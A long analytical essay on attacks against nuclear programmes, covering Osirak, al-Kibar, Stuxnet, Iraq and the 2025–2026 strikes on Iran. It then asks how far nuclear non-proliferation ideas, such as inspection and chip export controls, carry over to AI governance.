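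### What makes an attack more likely?

A few well-documented cases may not be typical. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They included only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons, which leaves out the Soviet threat of 1969. They then tested statistically which conditions were associated with an attack or with serious consideration of one.

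Three conditions made an attack more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state seeking the bomb, and widely different foreign policy interests. The estimated coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. Other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figure. That confirms the calculation but does not test the choice of cases, which depends on what governments have let historians see.

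In a 2009 version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps also reported that fear of retaliation or international condemnation does not deter attackers, and that states accept serious consequences if they think a rival's bomb would be dangerous enough. This seems to contradict the cases above, in which officials constantly worried about retaliation. One reason may be that leaders worry most about these consequences when the threat seems bearable. Robert Komer, one of Bundy's staff, wrote in 1963 that if Robert Johnson was right about China's caution, the United States had less incentive to attack. Another possible explanation is that a government that plans a strike and then abandons it out of fear still counts as having seriously considered one. If so, the data would be better evidence of which programmes become targets than of what stops an attack at the last moment.

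The conditions do not explain why the United States held back against China and North Korea. It had fought both in the Korean War, both had highly autocratic governments, and neither shared its foreign policy aims, so both were likely targets by these measures.

The cases in Fuhrmann's survey suggest that a state considering an attack often looks for a partner and gives up without one. The United States approached the Soviet Union about China. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States for help in attacking a South African plant and got no encouragement. India planned to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta together with Israel, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike before calling it off at the last minute. India also feared international condemnation. A partner can supply bases or aircraft, share the blame and, in the Soviet case, promise not to retaliate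 on the target's behalf. A government that cannot find a partner also learns that another state with similar worries does not think the danger justifies an attack.

Like Bas and Coe, a cross-national study from the Rising Powers Initiative found that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to having a nuclear weapon. The study also found that the risk drops sharply once the state has one, though not below the risk for states that never sought one.

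### Does the absence of nuclear war prove that restraint was right?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this does not prove that these governments were right to hold back. Burr and Richelson write that few people would dispute the wisdom of restraint towards China, and they may well be right that an attack would have done far more harm than good.

Four decisions are a very small sample. If each decision to hold back had carried a 10% risk of nuclear war, there would still have been about a 66% chance that none of the four led to one (0.9⁴). With a 20% risk each time, the chance would have been 41%. The record is good evidence against a risk much above one half, but it doesn't rule out far smaller risks that would still be alarming.

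The historical record can also make restraint look safer than it was, because only survivors can study it. If every nuclear war killed everyone who might have studied it, historians would always find a record without nuclear war, however dangerous restraint had been. This objection is weaker for smaller wars. A nuclear war between China and the Soviet Union in 1969 would have left plenty of people to write about it, so the fact that it didn't happen is some evidence that the risk was not enormous. The absence of a full-scale war between the superpowers in the 1980s is much weaker evidence that the risk was low.

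Robert Johnson's forecast is better evidence for restraint than the fact that the world survived. He predicted that China would be cautious and explained why, while Kennedy expected something close to disaster, and events mostly proved Johnson right. But he was judging one government at a time when it could not strike American cities, so his success is weak evidence of how a different rival would behave. The case against attacking the Soviet Union in 1950 does not depend on such a favourable forecast, because an attack would certainly have started a terrible war to avoid one that might never come.

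Counting only nuclear wars also leaves out the other harms of holding back. North Korea's arsenal threatens its neighbours and makes any future attack on it far more dangerous. North Korea also helped Syria build a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. Critics of the 1994 decision not to attack can reasonably count these harms against it, but only if an attack would have prevented them while doing less harm itself. War could have devastated Seoul, and North Korea might have rebuilt its programme. Despite its failings, the Agreed Framework stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for about eight years, longer than the four or five years Johnson expected to gain from bombing China.

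## What did attacks on nuclear programmes achieve?

Robert Johnson's guess that bombing China would gain four or five years was never tested. But other governments have attacked or sabotaged nuclear programmes, and enough is now known about several of these attacks to judge how long they delayed the programme, how they affected the target government's resolve, and whether they made the programme harder to observe.

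*Delay* is how much later the target gets a bomb than it would have without the attack. *Resolve* is how much its leaders want one. *Observation* is what inspectors and intelligence agencies can still see afterwards. An attack can improve one of these for the attacker and worsen the others. Suppose a half-hearted programme is ten years from a bomb and an attack destroys four years' work. If the ruler keeps up the same effort, he needs 14 years. If the attack makes him double his effort, he needs seven, three fewer than before the attack. If he also moves the work underground, the attacker may not find out about it until it is too late to stop him.

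### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq. The reactor had not yet started running, and Iraq never rebuilt it. For many years people cited the raid as proof that a single strike could end a nuclear programme.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources to show that Iraq had no real nuclear weapons programme before Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor. Iraq had scientists, ambitions and an interest in keeping the option open, but the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been on site. After the raid, Saddam Hussein set up a secret weapons programme. Its scientists chose to enrich uranium, which was slower and harder than using a reactor but easier to hide. The programme was badly run, yet a decade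 later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

Iraq's enemies knew little about its nuclear programme. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), the American target list at the start of the 1991 war contained two nuclear sites, and inspectors afterwards found more than 20. Iraq lost its programme because it invaded Kuwait, was defeated and had to admit inspectors who took the programme apart.

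The raid still has defenders. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 war, thanked the Israeli commander for making his job easier. If Saddam would have sought a bomb anyway, the raid forced him onto a slower route, and without it he might have had a weapon when he invaded Kuwait. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence weakens this defence because it suggests that the raid turned a vague ambition into a decision. But nobody can know what Saddam would have decided a few years later with a working reactor. Her account is strong evidence that the raid made Iraq more determined and led it to hide its work, but weaker evidence that it brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

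### Al-Kibar, 2007

Israel did better in Syria. In September 2007 it destroyed a nearly finished reactor that Syria had been building in secret, with North Korean help, at al-Kibar in the eastern desert. Syria didn't retaliate, and no evidence has emerged that it tried again.

Syria had one reactor, depended on one foreign supplier and had few nuclear scientists of its own, so it had much less to rebuild with than Iraq. Israel also said nothing in public for more than ten years, which allowed President Bashar al-Assad to deny that there had been a reactor and spared him the pressure to respond. Syria's civil war began in 2011, so the raid alone does not explain why Syria did not rebuild. Islamic State captured the area in 2014, and the raid may have kept a reactor out of its hands.

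Outsiders learned little from the site itself. Syria cleared the rubble, put up another building and let inspectors in once, in 2008. They found traces of uranium, and in 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. American intelligence agencies had been confident of that before the raid, but much less confident that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium.

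### Stuxnet, 2009 to 2010

Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. These fast-spinning machines separate the kind of uranium needed for reactors and bombs from the rest. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

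Within months, Iran replaced the centrifuges that the Stuxnet cyberattack had damaged. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) found from IAEA figures that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the period of the attack. It argued that the attack may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its programme. Others reply that capacity would have grown faster without the sabotage, which is plausible but hard to measure.

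Unlike the bombing raids, Stuxnet left the inspectors in place. Outsiders can estimate the damage only because the inspectors kept counting the centrifuges at Natanz. Stuxnet also left room for diplomacy. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its enrichment to 3.67%, far below the level needed for a bomb, and accepted closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement began to break down after the United States withdrew from it in 2018.

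### Iraq, 2003

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 partly because they wrongly believed that Saddam had restarted his nuclear programme. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported that the programme had ended in 1991 and that it had found no concerted effort to revive it. The invasion therefore did not delay a bomb, though it did remove a ruler who might have wanted one later. It also led to a long war in which violence killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

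An earlier attack had contributed to the mistake. In December 1998 the weapons inspectors left Iraq just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. Meanwhile, intelligence agencies relied on defectors, intercepted purchases and guesses about Saddam's intentions. The inspectors came back in November 2002, and the following March the head of the IAEA told the UN Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors were right, but by then the governments that wanted war no longer trusted their findings, and the invasion began less than two weeks after his report.

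### A wider comparison

In *Attacking the Atom*, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann (2011) compared attacks on nuclear programmes, from the Allied raids of the Second World War to the strike on al-Kibar, and asked whether each target's progress was slower than it would have been without the attack. Some attacks slowed the target down by destroying plants it could not easily replace or by making foreign suppliers more reluctant to help it. Others made little difference.

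The result shows that bombing sometimes works, but a government cannot use it to predict how long its own attack would delay the target's programme. Each estimate of delay depends on a judgement about what the target would otherwise have done, which people still dispute in the case of Osirak. There are also few cases, and many of the attacks took place during wars that disrupted the target's programme in other ways.

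### Iran in June 2025

Iran's nuclear programme was larger and more advanced than Iraq's in 1981 or Syria's in 2007. Iran was the only country without nuclear weapons to enrich uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons, as CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* reports. Iran denied wanting a bomb, and the IAEA had no indication of a systematic programme to build one. An attack on Iran would therefore target its ability to make a bomb quickly if it chose to.

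On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel attacked the next day and continued until 24 June. The United States joined on 22 June and bombed Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026), the attacks affected seven facilities containing nuclear material, as well as an unfinished reactor at Khondab, but did not affect 13 other facilities.

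Within days, officials disagreed about the damage. The BBC reported that week on a leaked assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, which the White House called "flat-out wrong". The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* sets out the competing claims, and the table adds two later claims.

| Date | Who | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
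| June 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency (leaked) | A setback of "maybe a few months" |
| June 2025 | Tulsi Gabbard, US Director of National Intelligence | Sites "destroyed"; "years" to rebuild them |
| 25 June 2025 | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Similar to Gabbard's |
| 29 June 2025 | President Trump | Programme "obliterated" |
| July 2025 | US Defense Department | A setback of up to about two years |
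| November 2025 | Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | "Considerably" delayed, but Iran can rebuild |

The leaked assessment was an early one, and the politicians who rejected it had just ordered the strikes or supported them. The estimates also measure different things. Gabbard was estimating how long Iran would need to rebuild three large sites. To make a few bombs, a state that already has highly enriched uranium needs only a much smaller plant that nobody has found, so Iran could be years from restoring Natanz but much closer to a first weapon.

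The physical damage was severe. *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*, a Reuters story published by Ynet in November 2025, reports that the attacks destroyed one of the three enrichment plants then operating and at least badly damaged the other two. Iranian officials have said the country stopped enriching because of this damage, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Darya Dolzikova of RUSI, a British defence think tank, wrote just after the American strikes that force could only roll the programme back "by degrees", and that much would depend on how the strikes affected Iran's resolve.

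### Where is the uranium?

Just before the attacks, Iran's stock of uranium at or near 60% enrichment weighed 440.9 kg by the IAEA's estimate. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. To estimate how many bombs a stock could make, the IAEA allows 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion, for each bomb. At 60%, Iran's stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough by that measure for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, to 90%. Reaching 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to enrich natural uranium to 90%, by the standard measure of enrichment effort.

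Much of the stock was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. Grossi said the agency's best estimate of the amount there was roughly 200 kg, according to AP's *Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium Likely Is Still at the Isfahan Site* (2026). A satellite photograph taken on 9 June 2025, four days before the war, shows a truck carrying 18 blue containers into one of the tunnels. The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026) reports that the IAEA believes some of the rest is at Natanz, and that Grossi thinks the attacks may have destroyed some of it. By the same yardstick, 200 kg would be enough for almost five bombs, so Iran could still have most of the material for a small arsenal even if the attacks had destroyed everything stored elsewhere.

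The main evidence that the uranium is still at Isfahan is that nobody has seen it leave. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance, and it asked to inspect the contents. Iran refused. In March, Grossi said observers had seen no movement that looked like a transfer. But satellite images show trucks much more reliably than they show what the trucks are carrying, and the whole stock is small enough to fit in a few dozen containers like those in the photograph.

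Inspectors were due to visit Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day Israel attacked, and they have never seen it. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is, whether it works or whether it holds any uranium. Iran says that attackers hit it, while Grossi said in April 2026 that they apparently had not. In November the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The shorter estimates of the delay would be right if the plant and a nearby stock of uranium enriched to 60% both survived.

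### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Their stated aims, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026), were to change the regime and strike Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Trump still maintained that the earlier strikes had obliterated the nuclear programme, but he also said that a main reason for the new war was to deny Iran a nuclear weapon.

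The attack interrupted negotiations. American and Iranian officials had held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, with Grossi advising on inspection. Technical talks were due to start in Vienna the following week. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), published the day before the war, described the negotiations as ongoing.

Nuclear sites seem to have been damaged less in the second war, perhaps because so much had already been destroyed. The IAEA saw damage to entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the working reactor at Bushehr. Attacks on Isfahan were lighter than in 2025. After three months of war, the agency had made no major changes to its assessment of the programme, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since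 February Shows Little Change*. The war may have achieved little against the programme, or the agency may have been unable to see what it achieved.

Iran's retaliation was far heavier than in 2025, when it fired missiles at Israel and at an American air base in Qatar. The British foreign secretary told Parliament that by 17 March 2026 Iran had fired more than 900 missiles and 3,000 drones at targets across 13 countries (Hansard, 2026). Air defences stopped most of them, but some damaged ports, airports, gas facilities and oil terminals, as well as the data centres described earlier. Iran also took control of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. In June, AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reported that fuel prices remained high worldwide and that Iranian drones had just killed one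 person and wounded dozens at Kuwait's main airport. Syria had quietly accepted the loss of its reactor, but Iran had much less reason to hold back because its attackers openly wanted to overthrow its government.

A conditional ceasefire began on 8 April. In June, American officials read journalists a draft memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). But by late August fighting had resumed and there were no talks on ending it, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026). Indirect contacts in New York in September brought no agreement. On 9 November, International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026) reported that Iran had ruled out sending the uranium abroad.

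In early December the two sides were still deadlocked. India TV's *Trump rules out deal with Iran* quotes Trump as saying the United States was "not looking for an agreement in any way, shape, or form". Iran's foreign ministry said it would not discuss the nuclear programme until the war and the blockade ended.

### What inspectors can still see

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day. The inspections stopped when the bombing began, and the agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but later that month Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted. Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement in November, after the IAEA's board demanded more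 information about the uranium.

By February 2026 inspectors had returned to every undamaged facility at least once, except a power station in the early stages of construction, but they had visited none of the damaged ones. The second war ended these visits, apart from trips to the Bushehr power station in June and September.

In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA still could not say where Iran's enriched uranium was or what condition it was in, and could not rule out that some had gone to military use. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Iran ruled out regular monitoring "under the present circumstances", but not all cooperation. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, but it had not checked Iran's for 17 months.

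Bombing caused only some of the gaps in what inspectors know. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying an agreement that gave inspectors wider access, and since then the IAEA has not been inside the workshops where Iran makes centrifuges. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) notes that the agency had admitted losing "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of the programme, even before the first attack. But inspectors could still count the enriched uranium until June 2025. That count is more urgent, because Iran would need a long time to make a bomb if it had centrifuges but no enriched uranium.

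Iran argues that inspection helps its enemies. Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports foreign minister Abbas Araghchi's complaint that the 2025 attacks came less than 24 hours after the board's resolution against Iran. In November 2026 Iran also objected to a US offer of $20 million for information about its nuclear work, saying the money could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi answers that Iran has a duty to admit inspectors whether or not it feels threatened. He is probably right about the treaty, but Iran's worry is not absurd, since a list of where a country keeps its uranium is useful to bombers as well as inspectors. Debs and Monteiro's peaceful outcome depends on states being able to see one another's programmes, and a state that expects to be attacked whatever it shows has little reason to open its programme to others.

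In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the referral is unlikely to have much effect, because Russia and China opposed it and can veto any action by the Council.

Iran remains a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though its commitment has weakened. In September 2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would not leave over the return of sanctions (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). By November 2026 members of parliament were debating withdrawal and a change of nuclear doctrine (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). On 23 November the head of parliament's security committee said that withdrawal bills were ready and that parliament would pass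 one quickly once the state's leaders decided to leave (TASS, *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). Leaving takes three months' notice, so threatening to leave is also a way to put pressure on other governments.

### Did the attacks on Iran work?

The case that the attacks worked starts with Iran's enrichment plants. In early June 2025 Iran had three plants running and enough 60% enriched uranium for ten bombs. It could have enriched that uranium to weapons grade within weeks. The attacks wrecked the plants, and there is no public evidence that Iran has enriched uranium since. Even Grossi, who opposes attacks on nuclear sites, called the damage "devastating". On this view, the surviving uranium that critics point to has become much harder to use, because the United States and Israel are ready to bomb any plant they find.

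Iran's lack of a bomb adds less to this case than it seems to, because Iran had none before the attacks either, although it had been close to one for years. It may have been choosing not to build one, in which case there was no bomb-building for the attacks to delay. And with the inspectors gone, outsiders would be less likely to notice if Iran had started building one.

Critics think the attacks gave Iran a stronger reason to build a bomb and made it easier to build one in secret. Two nuclear powers bombed Iran twice while it was just short of a weapon, but nobody has attacked North Korea, which built one. Grossi warned in March 2026 that some factions in the Iranian government might conclude that the country needed a bomb to be safe. There is little evidence that these factions have prevailed. Iran continues to say that it is not developing nuclear weapons, and speeches in parliament are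 weak evidence of what its leaders have decided. But a secret programme might leave few public traces, as Saddam's did in the 1980s.

The claim that the attacks of June 2025 removed the threat is the hardest to defend, because the governments that made it went to war again eight months later and cited the same threat as a reason. This resembles the case in the two-period example where victory wins only today's prize. Good evidence supports the more modest claim that the attacks destroyed most of Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium. How many months or years that gained depends on the uranium and on the plant at Isfahan, and nobody outside Iran can currently check either.

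Inspectors could clear up some of this quickly. If they entered the tunnels and found the containers with their seals unbroken, the worst fears about a secret dash for a bomb would be wrong. If the containers were gone, the attacks would look much less successful than they do now. Inspectors could also learn whether the new plant is more than a hall, and how many centrifuges Iran has left. They could not determine whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb. Historians needed Iraqi sources and about 30 years to reconstruct Saddam's decision. Inspectors also could not establish whether the talks in Geneva would have produced an agreement if the bombing had not begun two days after the last round.

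## How has non-proliferation reasoning been applied to AI, and where does it fail to fit?

Governments that feared the spread of nuclear weapons have mostly relied on a treaty, inspectors and control of supplies, and only occasionally on bombing. Many people now propose something similar for AI, and the United States already controls who may buy the best chips. A government that attacks a nuclear programme can at least point to a rule that nearly every state has accepted, but no such rule exists for AI today.

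### How nuclear non-proliferation works

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on little, but neither wanted more countries to get nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes their "tacit partnership", which led to serious negotiations in Geneva from 1965 and to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. States that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals, but they promised not to help other states get nuclear weapons and to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to build or acquire them, and in return kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they did not break the treaty when they built nuclear weapons.

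Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Its inspectors weigh the material, seal containers, install cameras and check that the totals add up. This works because nobody can make a bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce them are large and expensive. At first inspectors looked mainly at declared sites, which helped Iraq to hide its programme in the 1980s. In 1997 the IAEA introduced a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places at short notice.

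Exporting countries also coordinate what they sell. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, founded in the 1970s, generally sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accept inspection of all their nuclear work. They shut India out of this trade until 2008, when they granted it an exemption.

If inspectors find a violation, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, unless a permanent member vetoes the decision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause that lets one member attack another for breaking it. Israel and the United States decided on their strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran outside this system, and other governments have disputed their right to do so.

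### Treating chips like uranium

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study the 1940s, when physicists tried to keep their fission research secret and the United States offered to put atomic technology under international control. Others borrow ideas about deterrence, or use the IAEA and arms control treaties as models for new institutions. A more recent group looks at safety rules for nuclear power stations, which have little bearing on war.

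The most influential idea borrowed from non-proliferation is that governments should control chips as they control uranium. Chips are physical objects, unlike model files and research ideas, and very few companies can make the best ones. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", would have leading states regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and together withhold chips from countries that stayed out. Like the NPT, it offers other countries something in return for accepting limits.

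Some heads of AI companies also want an inspectorate. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman and two colleagues called for an international agency like the IAEA, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also suggested the IAEA as a guide. Researchers are less keen, and most of the analyses Hatz reviewed stress the limitations of the IAEA model, including the agency's own trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software that changes quickly.

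Her survey also contains a warning about timing. The Baruch Plan, the American offer of the 1940s, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent. One of the works she reviewed argues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. By that reasoning, China is unlikely to accept AI limits that lock in an American lead.

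### American chip controls at the end of 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the rules keep changing. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which extended the chip controls to most of the world and added a control on the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration never enforced it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased the rules for China by reviewing licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

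By November the US was tightening its policy again. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. This loophole has no nuclear equivalent, because uranium cannot be used remotely. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close it, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that would give a company based in China, or in one of 21 other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the maximum output of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than the many thousands needed to train a frontier model. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia,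 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the department thinks buyers there might pass them on.

Congress is close to tightening export controls further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips one generation ahead of the H200 for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act would make exporters track chips sent abroad. By then, Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China.

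Chip tracking is the nearest thing to nuclear safeguards in these bills. In the most promising method, a chip answers a signal from a server at a known location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away and cannot be in mainland China. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls it "indisputable" that smugglers are getting chips to China and other forbidden destinations. It concludes that tracking by signal is affordable and would produce useful leads, but has significant shortcomings and needs physical inspections to back it up.

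In March 2026 the chipmakers' trade association in America called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, but his account became easier to believe at the end of November, when Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to install software that can track its processors.

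The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March provides for weaker on-site checks than nuclear inspection does. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill lists on-site audits only as one option among several and calls them "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips first. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the text she quotes supports her reading. Even a surprise visit would show only where the chips were. IAEA inspectors can wipe dust from a wall and learn how far a plant has enriched uranium, but a chip carries no such trace of what it has computed.

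### How far does the comparison hold?

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium, with no substitute | Advanced chips, though more of the older ones or better methods can partly replace them |
| What outsiders can observe | Large plants; inspectors can measure the material | Large data centres, but not what they compute |
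| Civilian use | Power, medicine and research, at a limited number of sites | Almost every industry |
| Ownership | Governments, or companies under close state control | Mostly private companies |
| Ease of copying | A stolen design leaves the thief without the material | A stolen model is the finished product, though running it takes chips |
| Clear threshold | A test explosion | None |
| Rule a state could break | Its promise under the NPT | None |

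The ease of copying AI models may be the difference from nuclear weapons that most undermines attempts to control AI through its hardware. Soviet spies obtained detailed information about the first American bombs, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and reprocessing plants, and did not test a bomb until 1949. A spy who copies a trained model's weights avoids the expense of training it, and when a developer publishes the weights, no theft is needed.

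Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to limiting AI than it seems. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention because they stood to lose about $600 million a year in sales if left outside it. AI companies might accept limits for the same reason, but they can also resist them. In 2025, Nvidia led a successful campaign to remove an earlier chip bill from the defence package.

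The lack of a threshold matters most for any argument about force. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, so the IAEA can use a fixed quantity as its standard. No one knows how much computing power a dangerous model needs, and the amount falls as methods improve. Suppose states agreed to limit every training run to what 10,000 chips could do in a month, and developers then halved the computing needed for a given level of ability each year. After three years, the limit would permit models that would have needed 80,000 chips for a month when the states signed. Negotiators could lower the limit every year, but they would have to agree on each reduction.

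A nuclear test also reveals to everyone at once that a state has the bomb, but AGI may arrive without any such signal. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to follow the path of other technologies that are not physically destructive.

### The "dead zone" for arms control

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is especially hard to limit by agreement. They ask whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and businesses use it.

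Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because it combines two problems. Its military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors need to look closely to catch cheating, and it is used so widely that a close look would reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. States can manage either problem alone. Warships are part of a huge shipping industry, but they look different from cargo ships, so inspectors can count them without searching every shipyard. A civilian enrichment plant can look much like a military one, but an inspector who goes inside learns little about the country's tanks or banks. To find out whether an AI model served a military purpose, inspectors might need its algorithms, training data and plans for use. A government that handed these over would expose both its armed forces and its leading companies.

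An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) draws a starker contrast, arguing that civilian and military nuclear work are easy to separate because enriching uranium to bomb grade and separating plutonium have no peaceful purpose. This overstates the separation, since some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium and France puts plutonium into fuel for its power stations. Vaynman and Volpe's account fits the history better. Nuclear work is hard to classify as civilian or military, as the long argument over Iran's intentions shows, but it happens in few enough places for inspectors to watch it.

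Their argument is strongest against agreements that ban military AI and permit the rest. Under a limit on all very large training runs, whatever their purpose, inspectors would not have to distinguish military from civilian AI. They would have to count chips, check power use and confirm roughly how much computing had taken place. One study in Hatz's survey argues that states could make verifying AI agreements no harder than the verification they have managed with nuclear weapons, if they focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance. But a limit on all large training runs would also make every signatory give up civilian benefits, which the NPT never required.

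Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel instead. Its members would make military AI recognisable, for example by watermarking it digitally or running it on separate hardware, and would sell advanced military AI only to countries that did the same. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is one of their models. They admit that members would be tempted to cheat. They also admit that the cartel could work only if the first state to reach AGI did not gain a massive advantage that let it eliminate its adversaries. The plan would therefore fail if the danger that might tempt a state to attack were real.

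### Is there a real chokepoint?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the whole non-proliferation model for AI in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Enriched uranium and plutonium meet this condition, but they argue that chips do not. Smugglers already move large numbers of chips, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for the best hardware. They conclude that export controls can delay the spread of a technology but cannot prevent it.

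They also think AI is too general a technology to treat as a weapon, and that its strategic value increases gradually as it becomes more capable. Even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while a mediocre AI model does not. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

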